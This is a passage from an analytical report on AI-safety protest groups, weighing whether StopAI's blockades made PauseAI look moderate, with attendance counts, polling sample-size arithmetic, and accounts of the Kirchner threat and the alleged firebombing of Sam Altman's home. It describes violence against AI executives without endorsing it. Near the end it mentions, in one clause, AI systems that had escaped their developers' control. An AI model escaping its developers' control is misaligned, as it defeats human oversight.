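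StopAI also differs from the motorway protesters in its targets. It blocks the doors of AI companies, which inconveniences few members of the public. Just Stop Oil also targeted the industry it opposed in April 2022, when large numbers of its supporters blockaded oil depots. Social Change Lab found that people became more willing to take climate action after that campaign, but saw no such change after the M25 protests. It suspects that the public considers disruption more legitimate when it is aimed at the industry the protesters oppose. If that is right, StopAI is more likely to win sympathy outside OpenAI's offices than on a motorway, though far fewer people will notice.

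## Has StopAI made PauseAI look more moderate?

There is little sign that StopAI has made PauseAI look more moderate. No journalist, legislator or funder appears to have said publicly that PauseAI looks reasonable compared with StopAI. Some people do see PauseAI as moderate, but those who give a reason compare it with its own reputation or with other protests. PauseAI has grown quickly since the middle of 2025, but its largest protests took place in London, far from StopAI's blockades, and other causes explain the growth better.

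### How reporters describe PauseAI

Transformer's guide to the protest groups and Goldman's Fortune article both described PauseAI and StopAI in enough detail for readers to see that PauseAI was the more cautious group. But someone who read only Fortune's "anti-AI" headline, or WIRED's list of groups, would not learn that the two differed.

British reporters usually write about PauseAI without mentioning StopAI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on the London march of February 2026, compares PauseAI with its partner Pull the Plug. The two groups worry about different dangers, but both marched lawfully, so neither made the other look restrained. Foot's report on a PauseAI protest in September and Mills's account of the London marches that autumn also don't mention StopAI.

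Some coverage makes PauseAI sound milder than it is. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) described the September protesters as demanding stronger safeguards, although PauseAI wants an international halt. Anadolu Ajansı headlined its Turkish report on the November march *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* ("Hundreds of activists in England wanted tougher regulation of AI"). The marchers encouraged this reading with a placard saying it was not too late to regulate and speeches asking the government for stricter rules. PauseAI's own wording can therefore explain the mild coverage.

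The same Turkish report shows how easily the groups' names can merge. It translates "Pause AI" as "Yapay Zekayı Durdur", which means "Stop AI".

An Extinction Rebellion volunteer also found PauseAI's demand gentle. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), the volunteer wrote that the placards in February "weren't anti-technology" and described the mood as thoughtful and slow. Extinction Rebellion is famous in Britain for blocking roads, so British people who see PauseAI as the polite protesters are more likely to be comparing it with climate activists than with StopAI, a group of about 20 people in San Francisco.

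### Why PauseCon impressed one visitor

The clearest case of someone warming to PauseAI comes from PauseCon, a conference that PauseAI US held in Washington in 2026. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who attended in a personal capacity wrote afterwards that they agreed with PauseAI US's platform more than online arguments had led them to expect, even allowing for people being ruder online.

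Most of the reasons concerned what the organisers taught. They told volunteers to be nonviolent, obey the law scrupulously and state their real fears frankly. They also prepared short answers to the usual objections to a treaty:

- China would not want to lose control of AI either.
- The United States and the Soviet Union made agreements despite their hostility.
- Inspectors could verify a halt because the production of AI chips depends on a few suppliers.

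In her talk, Elmore recommended "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", which did not fit well with lessons on speaking politely to officials. But the visitor did not hear anyone encourage volunteers to attack people on social media.

The visitor's account compares PauseAI US with its reputation and does not mention StopAI. It suggests that some people in AI safety think worse of PauseAI than its conduct deserves. StopAI might have contributed to that opinion, but so might Elmore's own posts.

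As part of the conference, PauseAI US arranged meetings in Congress for at least 60 volunteers. The volunteers first asked for a treaty and a public statement on the risk of extinction. As a compromise, they could ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. PauseAI US was creating its own contrast, since a domestic bill sounds modest after a request for a worldwide halt.

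In the visitor's meetings, one staffer asked how soon dangerous AI might arrive, and another asked whether PauseAI US worked with the AI companies, which it does not. Connor Leahy, a guest speaker, recalled a rude staffer who had asked whether he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy replied that a halt by one country alone would obviously be foolish and that the rivals needed to negotiate, which seemed to make the staffer think. In these few conversations, the worry staffers voiced was about China, and the visitor reports no questions about StopAI or blockades. However, staffers are usually polite and may keep such doubts to themselves.

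### Critics who still find PauseAI too radical

PauseAI US tells its volunteers that it "cautiously" supports some technical research on making AI systems safe. One reader of the PauseCon account complained that many people consider this a moderate position, and called it insane.

The reader argued that it is hard to stop everyone from developing AI, because many developers see no danger and cheaper computing makes their task easier every year. A worried researcher who leaves the field can therefore slow AI down only a little. An international agreement could do more but may never come, so the reader thought the world badly needs alignment research in case it doesn't. Defenders of PauseAI US answered that some work promoted as safety research mainly makes AI more capable, and that researchers are so far behind that more money probably would not produce a solution in time.

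This dispute is a small test of the contrast effect. The reader judged cautious support for some research against the amount of research the world needs, and found it reckless. Compared with StopAI's belief that nobody can control AGI, it should have looked generous.

Other critics dislike how PauseAI protests. One accused it of "juvenile stunts" that made AI safety look less serious, and recalled its members calling Sam Altman and Dario Amodei evil. Asked for evidence, the critic found a video in which protesters chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck" and that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were "reckless". The critic conceded probably misremembering the word "evil", but still thought the chants would put off people who knew little about AI.

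A defender thought "reckless" was tame compared with other protesters' signs that accused a university of funding genocide. The comparison made PauseAI look moderate to the defender, but the radicals in it had nothing to do with AI.

Another complaint is that PauseAI gets in the way of professionals. One commenter compared AI policy to a football match in which an amateur insists on joining a skilled team, embarrasses it and makes mistakes the others have to cover for. A PauseAI supporter replied that none of the professionals was trying to score. Another participant called this completely false but said they could not explain why, and the supporter answered that the secrecy was part of the problem. People who work on AI policy from the inside may well have achievements they cannot discuss, but outsiders then cannot check whether PauseAI endangers those achievements.

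The most thorough critic argued that PauseAI was copying the climate movement too early. The critic wrote that climate activists had a scientific consensus behind them, whereas blockading an AI company's office to warn of extinction "will just make you look like a doomsayer caricature". PauseAI forbids blockades, but StopAI is known for them. The critic may have meant a hypothetical protest. If the critic instead confused the two groups, StopAI had made PauseAI look more radical to at least one person.

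The same critic feared that PauseAI's alliances with artists and environmentalists would divert it into fighting image generators. PauseAI has since marched with such partners. PauseAI UK thinks its name offers some protection, because a group called PauseAI cannot easily drop its demand for a pause.

### How many people march with PauseAI?

PauseAI UK started very small. Jones reports in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI* that around 20 people turned out in Parliament Square in February 2025. A protest that summer attracted a few dozen.

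Reports of the march on 28 February 2026 give different attendance figures because they count different things. Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and PauseAI (2026) said in its press release that "more than 300" had marched. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers the whole day, including an assembly after the march. The best figures are therefore about 300 for the march and 500 for the whole event. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer remembered "thousands", which is hard to believe when the organisers claimed only hundreds.

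PauseAI UK says that it and Pull the Plug were present in equal numbers, so its share of the 300 was probably closer to 150.

The figure of 1,000 for the march on 21 November 2026 is less certain. Mills did not say who counted, and Anadolu Ajansı reported "hundreds", which could mean 400 people or 900. If PauseAI is right that the march was its largest, attendance was between just over 300 and about 1,000.

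Even a turnout of 1,000 would not be far above the existing trend. PauseAI UK estimated that its protests had doubled in size roughly every seven months. In a discussion of *One year of PauseAI UK*, a sceptical commenter calculated that 300 marchers in early 2026 would become 600 by October. At the same rate, the number would reach 300 × 2^(8.7/7), or about 710, by 21 November, almost nine months after the February march. The trend rests on only a few rough counts, so neither 500 marchers nor 1,000 would need a special explanation such as StopAI.

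### Money and access to politicians

PauseAI's access to politicians improved faster than its finances. In August 2025, 63 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. In December, PauseAI UK helped organise a debate on AI safety in Parliament, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. Two months later, PauseAI UK ran a conference in the European Parliament on behalf of PauseAI Global. The speakers included Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, who had a leading role in writing the EU's AI Act.

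PauseAI UK also showed a film in Parliament in October 2025, about a failed attempt to regulate AI in California. The filmmaker, Michaël Trazzi, had been on hunger strike outside DeepMind a month earlier. His hunger strike did not prevent the screening, which is mildly encouraging for people who worry that links to radicals will hurt PauseAI, although Trazzi had broken no law and was not acting for StopAI.

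Donors did not respond to StopAI the way Haines found they responded to radicals in the civil rights movement. In June 2026, when PauseAI UK was about to lose its funding from PauseAI Global, an appeal had raised only about £5,000 towards a year's costs. Meanwhile, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, which recruits and trains people for AI safety work. If StopAI has made donors more willing to fund moderate groups, PauseAI UK had received little of that money by then.

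| Period | StopAI and its founders | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to February 2025 | Blockades at OpenAI | About 20 people protest in Parliament Square |
| June to September 2025 | Lawful protests; Reichstadter's hunger strike | A few dozen protest in London; 63 politicians sign a letter; Future of Life Institute grant |
| October to December 2025 | Subpoena for Altman; Kirchner's expulsion; Reichstadter's arrest | Film and debate in the British Parliament |
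| February 2026 | Defendants await trial | About 300 march in London; conference in the European Parliament |
| June to November 2026 | Kaufmyn's conviction in June and week in jail in August | Money shortage in June; tens of thousands of British sign-ups in September; between 300 and 1,000 march in November |

The blockades did not visibly increase attendance in London, where PauseAI's protests still drew fewer than 50 people in the summer of 2025. Attendance rose sharply between then and February 2026, a period that includes the hunger strikes and the subpoena. The timing allows for a connection, but one is unlikely. The marchers Transformer asked in February had not been following that week's biggest AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so they probably did not know about a subpoena served on a theatre stage in San Francisco three months earlier.

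The September sign-ups also came too late to be attributed to the jailing of Kaufmyn on 14 August. Foot, writing on 18 September, dated the surge to the previous fortnight, around the time of Coxon's warning. If Kaufmyn's sentence had moved people to join, the increase should have begun in August, when newspapers were covering the sentence.

The location of PauseAI's largest protests is another reason for doubt. StopAI held its blockades in San Francisco, but PauseAI UK says London has consistently hosted larger PauseAI protests than any other city. The comparison is rough because London is also a centre of AI research, but if blockades brought recruits to moderates nearby, one would expect San Francisco's PauseAI protests to be larger.

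None of this shows that StopAI did no harm. PauseAI might have grown even faster without it.

### What else could explain the growth?

Developments in AI have also given people reasons to join. Before the September protest, news outlets reported on AI agents hacking companies and on Coxon's warning. On the day of the protest, Louise Haigh, the British prime minister's deputy, told a trade union congress that the government should "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing AI.

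PauseAI UK expected advances in AI to bring in most of its recruits. It thinks people differ in how much evidence they need before they worry about superhuman AI. A few need little, most need more, and some need a great deal. On this view, each new system makes more people worry, and those who then search for something to do find the group with "pause" in its name. The group would therefore grow faster as AI improves, whether or not StopAI exists.

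Many protesters have more immediate worries. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes artists and activists organising over copyright, jobs and creative control. At the February march, a group of picture-book authors and illustrators carried a flag calling AI "the thief of everything", and other marchers were angry about data centres and their water use. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* estimated a roughly one-in-three chance that millions of people would become angry enough to protest within two years, and considered AI replacing large numbers of workers the most likely trigger.

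PauseAI US has encountered the same anger about AI on the street. An organiser at PauseCon said that passers-by at a signature table asked whether the petition was for or against AI, and many grabbed it and signed when they heard "against". They do not seem to have needed a more extreme group to make PauseAI look moderate.

PauseAI's own work has mattered too. Its first PauseCon, in London in June 2025, trained about 60 volunteers from several countries. PauseAI advertised the February 2026 march as the first to unite AI activist groups with different concerns, which brought in Pull the Plug's supporters. PauseAI UK also holds conferences close to its protests, because people sign up more readily for a talk than a march, and organisers can then invite them to both.

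Other AI protests were growing at the same time. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026) reported that more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic as its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). PauseAI's London march took place within days of that protest.

### Why a poll would miss StopAI's effect

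Polls cannot settle the question either, because too few people have heard of StopAI. If, for illustration, 5% of people had heard of it and this made them 3 percentage points more likely to support PauseAI, support in the whole population would rise by 0.05 × 3, or 0.15 percentage points. Detecting StopAI's effect on a 100-point rating scale would take hundreds of thousands of respondents, and a yes-or-no question about support would take even more.

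A pollster could look for this rise by asking one random sample before StopAI's protests and another afterwards. If about half the public supports PauseAI, the number of people needed in each sample is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*²

Here *d* is the change in support, written as a fraction. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the pollster an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). For a rise of 0.15 points, *d* is 0.0015 and *n* is about 1.7 million, so the pollster would have to question about 3.4 million people in total.

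An experiment could use far fewer people than the poll. Researchers could show one group material about both StopAI and PauseAI and another group material about PauseAI alone. Everyone in the first group would then know about StopAI, so the full 3-point difference would appear. With *d* at 0.03, each group needs about 4,400 people. The effect is 20 times larger than in the poll, so the required sample is 20², or 400, times smaller.

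Polls usually survey one or two thousand people. Between two polls of 1,000, support can easily appear to rise or fall by 4 points by chance. Polls that showed no change would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether StopAI had helped or harmed PauseAI.

A large rise in support for PauseAI would not be evidence that StopAI had helped either. If 5% of people know StopAI and half of them already support PauseAI, StopAI could add at most 2.5 points, even if it converted everyone in the other half. If support rose by 10 points, at least three-quarters of the increase would have to come from something else.

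Pollsters could compare respondents who had heard of StopAI with those who had not. In a poll of 2,000 people, only about 100 would have heard of it, so the margin of error for their support would be about 10 points. They probably also read more about AI than other respondents, and that reading may have led them to support a pause.

An experiment in which people are randomly assigned to see the material or not avoids this problem, but its results would apply only to the few people who know of StopAI and can tell it apart from PauseAI.

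## Have threats and violence damaged PauseAI's reputation?

Violence has embarrassed PauseAI, but there is little sign of lasting damage. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to Sam Kirchner, StopAI's co-founder. Five months later someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home, and the man accused of it had posted in PauseAI's public chat. By July 2026 no court had convicted either man of violence.

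### Kirchner and the OpenAI lockdown

Most of what is public about the first case comes from StopAI. In a statement reproduced alongside WIRED's report, the group said Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its funds. The member was Matthew Hall, one of its leaders. According to StopAI, Kirchner also renounced nonviolence, and Hall feared he might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees.

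StopAI kept Kirchner away from the money, told the police and expelled him. It said members met him later on the day of the assault, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to admit publicly what he had done. They last heard from him on the evening of Thursday 20 November. The next morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked, with no sign of him, and the group warned security staff at the large American AI companies.

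Shortly before 11 that morning, San Francisco police received a 911 call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. A recording of police radio included a claim that he might have bought weapons. OpenAI told its staff to stay inside, remove their badges when they left, and avoid wearing clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of its security team said there was no sign of an active threat.

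It is unclear what Kirchner threatened to do. According to Goldman, callers told the police that he had spoken of going to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". StopAI said it knew of no specific threat. The callers may have heard something StopAI had not, or they may have been repeating StopAI's own fears in stronger words. Nobody attacked the offices. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026, so no court had tested the claims against him.

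StopAI acted responsibly by giving its warnings, but they probably hurt its reputation somewhat. It helped to alert the companies, and its name then appeared in reports of a possible attack. A group that cared more about its image might have kept quiet and hoped that Kirchner would calm down.

The group's wording did not help. It ended its statement by telling Kirchner that its members cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". One reader replied that Kirchner had to stop working on AI in any capacity. Another thought StopAI only meant that he had not seriously hurt anyone. StopAI feared that Kirchner might harm himself as well as others, so it was trying to persuade him to come home and reassure frightened strangers in the same message.

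PauseAI US responded with its statement of separation, although few people had accused it of anything.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the second case, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, is accused of travelling to San Francisco to kill Altman. In a sworn statement, *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owned. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody.

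At about 5 a.m. he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document.

In the first part, titled "Your Last Warning", the writer stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, advocated killing others, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a version of the document to people at his former college that day.

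Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives (five to 20 years in prison) and possessing an unregistered firearm (up to 10 years). The firearm charge concerns an incendiary device, which federal law counts as a firearm. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney for the Northern District of California promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

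He also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

His lawyers dispute how serious the attack was and why it happened. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). By July she was saying that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the court heard that month that his diagnosis made him eligible for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now. The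 judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial.

Police have also looked for a possible accomplice. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that a young woman phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, and that two days after the attack a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and Maxwell mentions no link between the woman and any campaign group.

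### The suspect was closer to PauseAI

Moreno-Gama had more contact with PauseAI than with StopAI. He joined PauseAI's public server on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. On 3 December 2025, less than two weeks after the OpenAI lockdown, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that none of the suspect's messages explicitly called for violence. Moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous, but PauseAI did not say whether it was the message about midnight. Nobody reading that message in December could have known whether "act" meant joining a march or throwing a firebomb.

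StopAI says its contact with Moreno-Gama was much briefer. Several months before the attack, he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he never posted there again.

Both organisations condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member. PauseAI added that he had attended no events, joined no campaigns and received no support. It banned him when it learned of the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI sensibly disclosed the deletions itself, since they would have looked much worse if a reporter had discovered them.

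Holly Elmore told Goldman that Moreno-Gama "didn't get any further in onboarding", so PauseAI evidently uses the server to bring in volunteers as well as for discussion. His link with the organisation was still slight. Anyone can join the server, and a large open forum for people who fear AI is an obvious place for a frightened young man to go.

A negative radical flank effect occurs when radicals cause the moderates' loss, and these contacts do not clearly fit that description. StopAI did not send Moreno-Gama to PauseAI's server, and reporters would still have found his 34 messages if he had never visited StopAI's forum. The Kirchner case fits better, because StopAI's co-founder brought PauseAI into an article about a threat. But he had left the group by then, and StopAI had reported him.

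### Whom did reporters name?

Reports on the two cases treated the groups inconsistently. Some of the most detailed accounts of the attack on Altman's home mention neither group.

| Source | Subject | Groups named |
|---|---|---|
| WIRED, November 2025 | OpenAI lockdown | StopAI, No AGI and PauseAI |
| Villalobos, April 2026 | Federal allegations | Neither PauseAI nor StopAI |
| Goldman, April 2026 | The groups after the attack | Both, in the headline |
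| Maxwell, June 2026 | Search for a possible accomplice | Neither |
| ABC7 San Francisco, July 2026 | Court hearing | Neither |

The federal complaint mentions neither group, but this is only weak evidence in their favour. Villalobos explained that she had included only the facts needed to justify an arrest, and a suspect's chat history would not have been one of them. Still, the omission meant that someone who followed the case through the courts could easily have heard nothing about PauseAI.

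Online commentators and the press linked PauseAI to the attack. PauseAI complained that a few commentators had called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist", and that some were using the attack to portray the whole AI safety movement as extremist. Goldman's Fortune article introduced PauseAI and StopAI as groups "facing questions after the attack". Many people probably first heard of PauseAI through a headline that also mentioned an attack.

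Reporters also had trouble telling apart the two organisations that share PauseAI's name. Moreno-Gama posted on the global network's server, but Elmore, whose American organisation had separate channels, faced much of the questioning. "When I landed, suddenly I was getting these questions," she told Goldman. She felt "really smeared". In this case, the confusion between PauseAI Global and PauseAI US may have harmed Elmore more than the confusion between PauseAI and StopAI.

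By the summer, journalists were fitting both cases into a wider story. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article that began with Kirchner's sit-ins and then cited the attack on Altman as an example of the movement's most extreme end. In Israel, קאהאן (2026) wrote in *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* ("A leader of the resistance to AI has vanished and the activists are preparing for war") that Kirchner's disappearance was raising fears of a violent struggle against technology companies. Kirchner was still missing, and there was no new violence by him to report.

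Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, attributed a rise in threats to growing public opposition to AI. They described a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby five days after the attack and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. They also described another man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name and allegedly threatened its employees' children over a supposed theft.

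Unwelcome supporters can link PauseAI to violence, as hostile critics do. PauseAI can ban people from its own server, but it cannot control what strangers write elsewhere. In the comments on Slashdot's article, one reader proposed paying the legal bills of Moreno-Gama, who was accused of attempted murder, and suggested that people who preferred nonviolence give money to StopAI or PauseAI. Another replied that political violence was evil.

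Press coverage was mixed both before and after these cases. Journalists treated the hunger strikes of September 2025 mainly as a curiosity or a moral protest. Less than a year later, after the lockdown and the firebombing, several outlets wrote sympathetically about Wynd Kaufmyn's week in jail. If the violence had permanently changed how reporters saw StopAI, they would probably have criticized her for breaking the law.

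### Did PauseAI lose meetings, members, money or allies?

The most certain harm was lost time. When the attack happened, Elmore was travelling to Washington to finish preparing a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She spent part of that week answering questions about a man she had no reason to think was closely involved with her organisation.

Goldman mentions no cancelled meetings, but a cautious legislator could have declined an invitation without telling PauseAI US why.

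Tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign in September 2026, five months after the attack, and its November march was probably its largest. A severe and lasting loss of reputation in Britain is therefore unlikely. This is weaker evidence about the United States, where both cases happened and where people were more likely to have heard of them. PauseAI might also have grown faster without the attack.

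The effect on PauseAI's funding is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute was still its largest single funder when Goldman wrote, days after the attack. PauseAI was short of money that summer, but it always had been. The attack may have made some donors more nervous because the firebombing suspect was on the server, especially donors with a rule like the one attributed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

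Other groups were still willing to march with StopAI after the Kirchner case. Four months after the lockdown, it marched in the same San Francisco coalition as representatives of PauseAI. The attack on Altman worried StopAI's own people more. Valerie Sizemore, one of its five leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being too closely associated with it.

PauseAI did lose one important ally in 2026, when it broke with PauseAI US over Elmore's habit of condemning individuals. The attack on Altman was not the stated reason, but it may have made such language seem more dangerous. PauseAI had just had to explain its link to a man with a list of executives' names, so it had an obvious reason to worry about allies insulting executives. In a later essay, it condemned the attack and said it avoided personal attacks because it considered them unethical, whether or not they worked.

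Lawful campaigners may also face closer surveillance. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, reported that the company was building such a system. Anthropic had reason to want better warning of threats after the incidents Ellis and colleagues described. But a system for tracking activists in general would also cover people who had only written to their senator, and might discourage some of them from joining PauseAI. Krištopaitytė's report does not establish that the attack on Altman prompted the project.

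### Does talk of extinction radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks that campaigners share responsibility for the violence even if they never call for it. She told Goldman that prominent figures such as Eliezer Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is near, and that some of those who listen are young, anxious and looking for a purpose. If they believe that everyone they love is about to die, she argued, a few may decide that violence is justified.

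Weiss-Blatt pointed to *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to understand how little time may be left. She accepted that Elmore never advocates violence in it, but said Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom". Moreno-Gama's message about midnight sounds rather like the film's title. That may be a coincidence, because people have used midnight as an image of catastrophe since the early days of nuclear weapons.

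Some evidence supports her argument. The document that police found on Moreno-Gama discussed extinction at length. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by GNET, an academic network that studies extremism, also cites a study that found a strong association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. But the association does not show that the fear causes the support. People who distrust every powerful institution might both fear technology and approve of violence. Telling a researcher that violence is sometimes justified is also very different from preparing an attack.

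Fears other than extinction have also driven recent violence. In the same month as the attack on Altman, someone fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councilman's home and left a note that read "no data centers". Campaigners against data centres usually complain about noise, water and electricity, and that dispute would have existed without PauseAI and StopAI.

If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his lawyer claims, fear of AI may have given his illness a target without causing it. This would weaken the case for blaming campaigners, but it would not fully answer Weiss-Blatt's concern about vulnerable people, because a message that is harmless to almost everyone could still be dangerous to them.

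Her argument also applies to people who do not campaign. PauseAI's essay quotes Altman's warning that getting AI wrong could mean "lights out for all of us". One Slashdot reader thought AI executives should have expected trouble when they issued dire warnings and claimed to have no choice but to continue. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported a similar view from specialists, who thought describing AI as both disruptive and inevitable could make people desperate.

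The two explanations complement each other. Frightened people usually see a doctor, contact a politician or join a protest. Fear becomes more dangerous when they also believe that nothing lawful will work. A company that calls superintelligence inevitable encourages that belief, and so does an activist who puts the risk of extinction above 99% and says only a few years are left. PauseAI tries to avoid encouraging it by saying that a pause is achievable, and rejects the label "doomer" for that reason.

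How much campaigners should change their message depends on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. If the risk is tiny, frightening people about it does harm for no benefit. If it is anywhere near the 10% to 20% that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated, keeping quiet to avoid upsetting a few unstable people would be much worse. The disagreement between Weiss-Blatt's critics and supporters therefore tends to start with how dangerous AI is, rather than with violence.

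### Campaigners and extremists

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warned Goldman that it was easy to confuse people who want to destroy technology by force with those who want to regulate or pause it. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He compared the groups with the Luddites, English textile workers who objected to the way employers introduced machines. He said nobody listened to the Luddites' concerns and they eventually turned to violence.

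Lubrano's distinction clearly puts PauseAI on the peaceful side. StopAI is harder to classify because it wants to eliminate far more technology than PauseAI does. GNET's account of violent extremism includes people whose ultimate aim is to destroy one kind of technology, such as AI. StopAI has a similar aim, but it wants governments to achieve this by law and forbids its members even to damage property. Classifying StopAI by its goal alone would therefore group it with people whose methods it rejects.

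One AI safety campaigner, who had phoned AI companies to warn them about Kirchner, feared that a few crimes could get a whole movement labelled as violent. The campaigner gave the example of "ecoterrorism", a word that became common after a small number of arson attacks and tree-spikings (driving metal into trees to make cutting them dangerous), even though most environmentalists have never hurt anyone.

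The same campaigner guessed that movements usually turn violent because governments or opponents use violence against them, not because of what they believe, but admitted there are exceptions. Some people who bombed abortion clinics said they were preventing murder, which is close to the reasoning that worries Weiss-Blatt. This suggests that the belief that mass killing is taking place can inspire a few attackers, while the overwhelming majority of people who share it never become violent.

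### Does peaceful protest give people an alternative?

Sizemore drew the opposite conclusion to Weiss-Blatt. She told Goldman that the attack made StopAI's work more important because the group was there "to give people something other than violence to do". PauseAI made the same case in its statement, arguing that if peaceful organisations disappeared, frightened people would still be frightened, but alone, with nobody to urge restraint.

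The two cases offer little support for this theory. Kirchner led the blockades, so he had more opportunity for nonviolent action than almost anyone, but according to StopAI he lost faith in it. Moreno-Gama found both groups but didn't take part in either one's campaigns. StopAI's moderator gave him the right answer about violence, and he left. The rule kept violent talk off the forum, but also meant nobody there would see what he said next.

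But if a lonely student joined a PauseAI march, made friends and stopped thinking about violence, no newspaper would report it. The known cases are therefore all failures, and cannot show how often peaceful groups calm people down. They do show that having an outlet is sometimes not enough, and that a group needs someone willing to call the police, as StopAI did.

### Blockades and violence do different kinds of harm

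StopAI's civil disobedience would have drawbacks even if nobody had threatened OpenAI or attacked Altman. The blockades led to arrests and a conviction, and they annoy people who think protesters should obey the law. Even lawful tactics can put people off. In the online discussion *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, a commenter argued that Guido Reichstadter's fast would mostly reach people who already agreed with him and that attention might encourage others to starve themselves. The commenter also reported the post to the forum's moderators. Another participant thought effective altruists were too quick to conclude that such protests were useless.

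These complaints are about judgement and taste. Complaints about violence are far more serious, and PauseAI cannot avoid them in the same way. Its ban on lawbreaking keeps it out of StopAI's court cases, but did not protect it from such complaints when a suspected firebomber turned out to have used PauseAI's server.

News reports tend not to separate the two kinds of harm. WIRED's article on the lockdown also mentioned the arrests at the February 2025 blockade, and Goldman wrote that the attack on Altman had renewed scrutiny of StopAI's earlier protests. By April 2026, the chained door at the blockade could look like an early warning rather than the publicity stunt it had seemed at the time.

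Kirchner's path from blockades to an alleged threat gives that reading some support. Kaufmyn's path is evidence against it, since she blocked the same doors, accepted a jail sentence and then began lobbying San Francisco's supervisors. Moreno-Gama is not known to have joined any blockade. By December 2026, when Pho wrote about the latest hunger strike outside Anthropic, most AI safety advocates were strikingly reluctant to take drastic measures, given how urgent they believed the danger to be.

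## Have the two groups made ordinary AI regulation look moderate?

PauseAI and StopAI have probably done little to make ordinary AI regulation look moderate. PauseAI also counts as radical in this comparison, because the international halt it wants goes far beyond rules on testing, transparency or liability. But when legislators and their allies in California and New York argued for such rules in 2024 and 2025, they compared them with earlier bills, AI companies' promises and the rules for other businesses. In 2026 a halt became a respectable demand, and the politicians and nonprofits who took it up pointed to AI systems that had escaped their developers' control and to the companies' warnings.

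### The bill that made SB 53 look mild

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns. It sets no specific safety standards and does not stop anyone from training a model.

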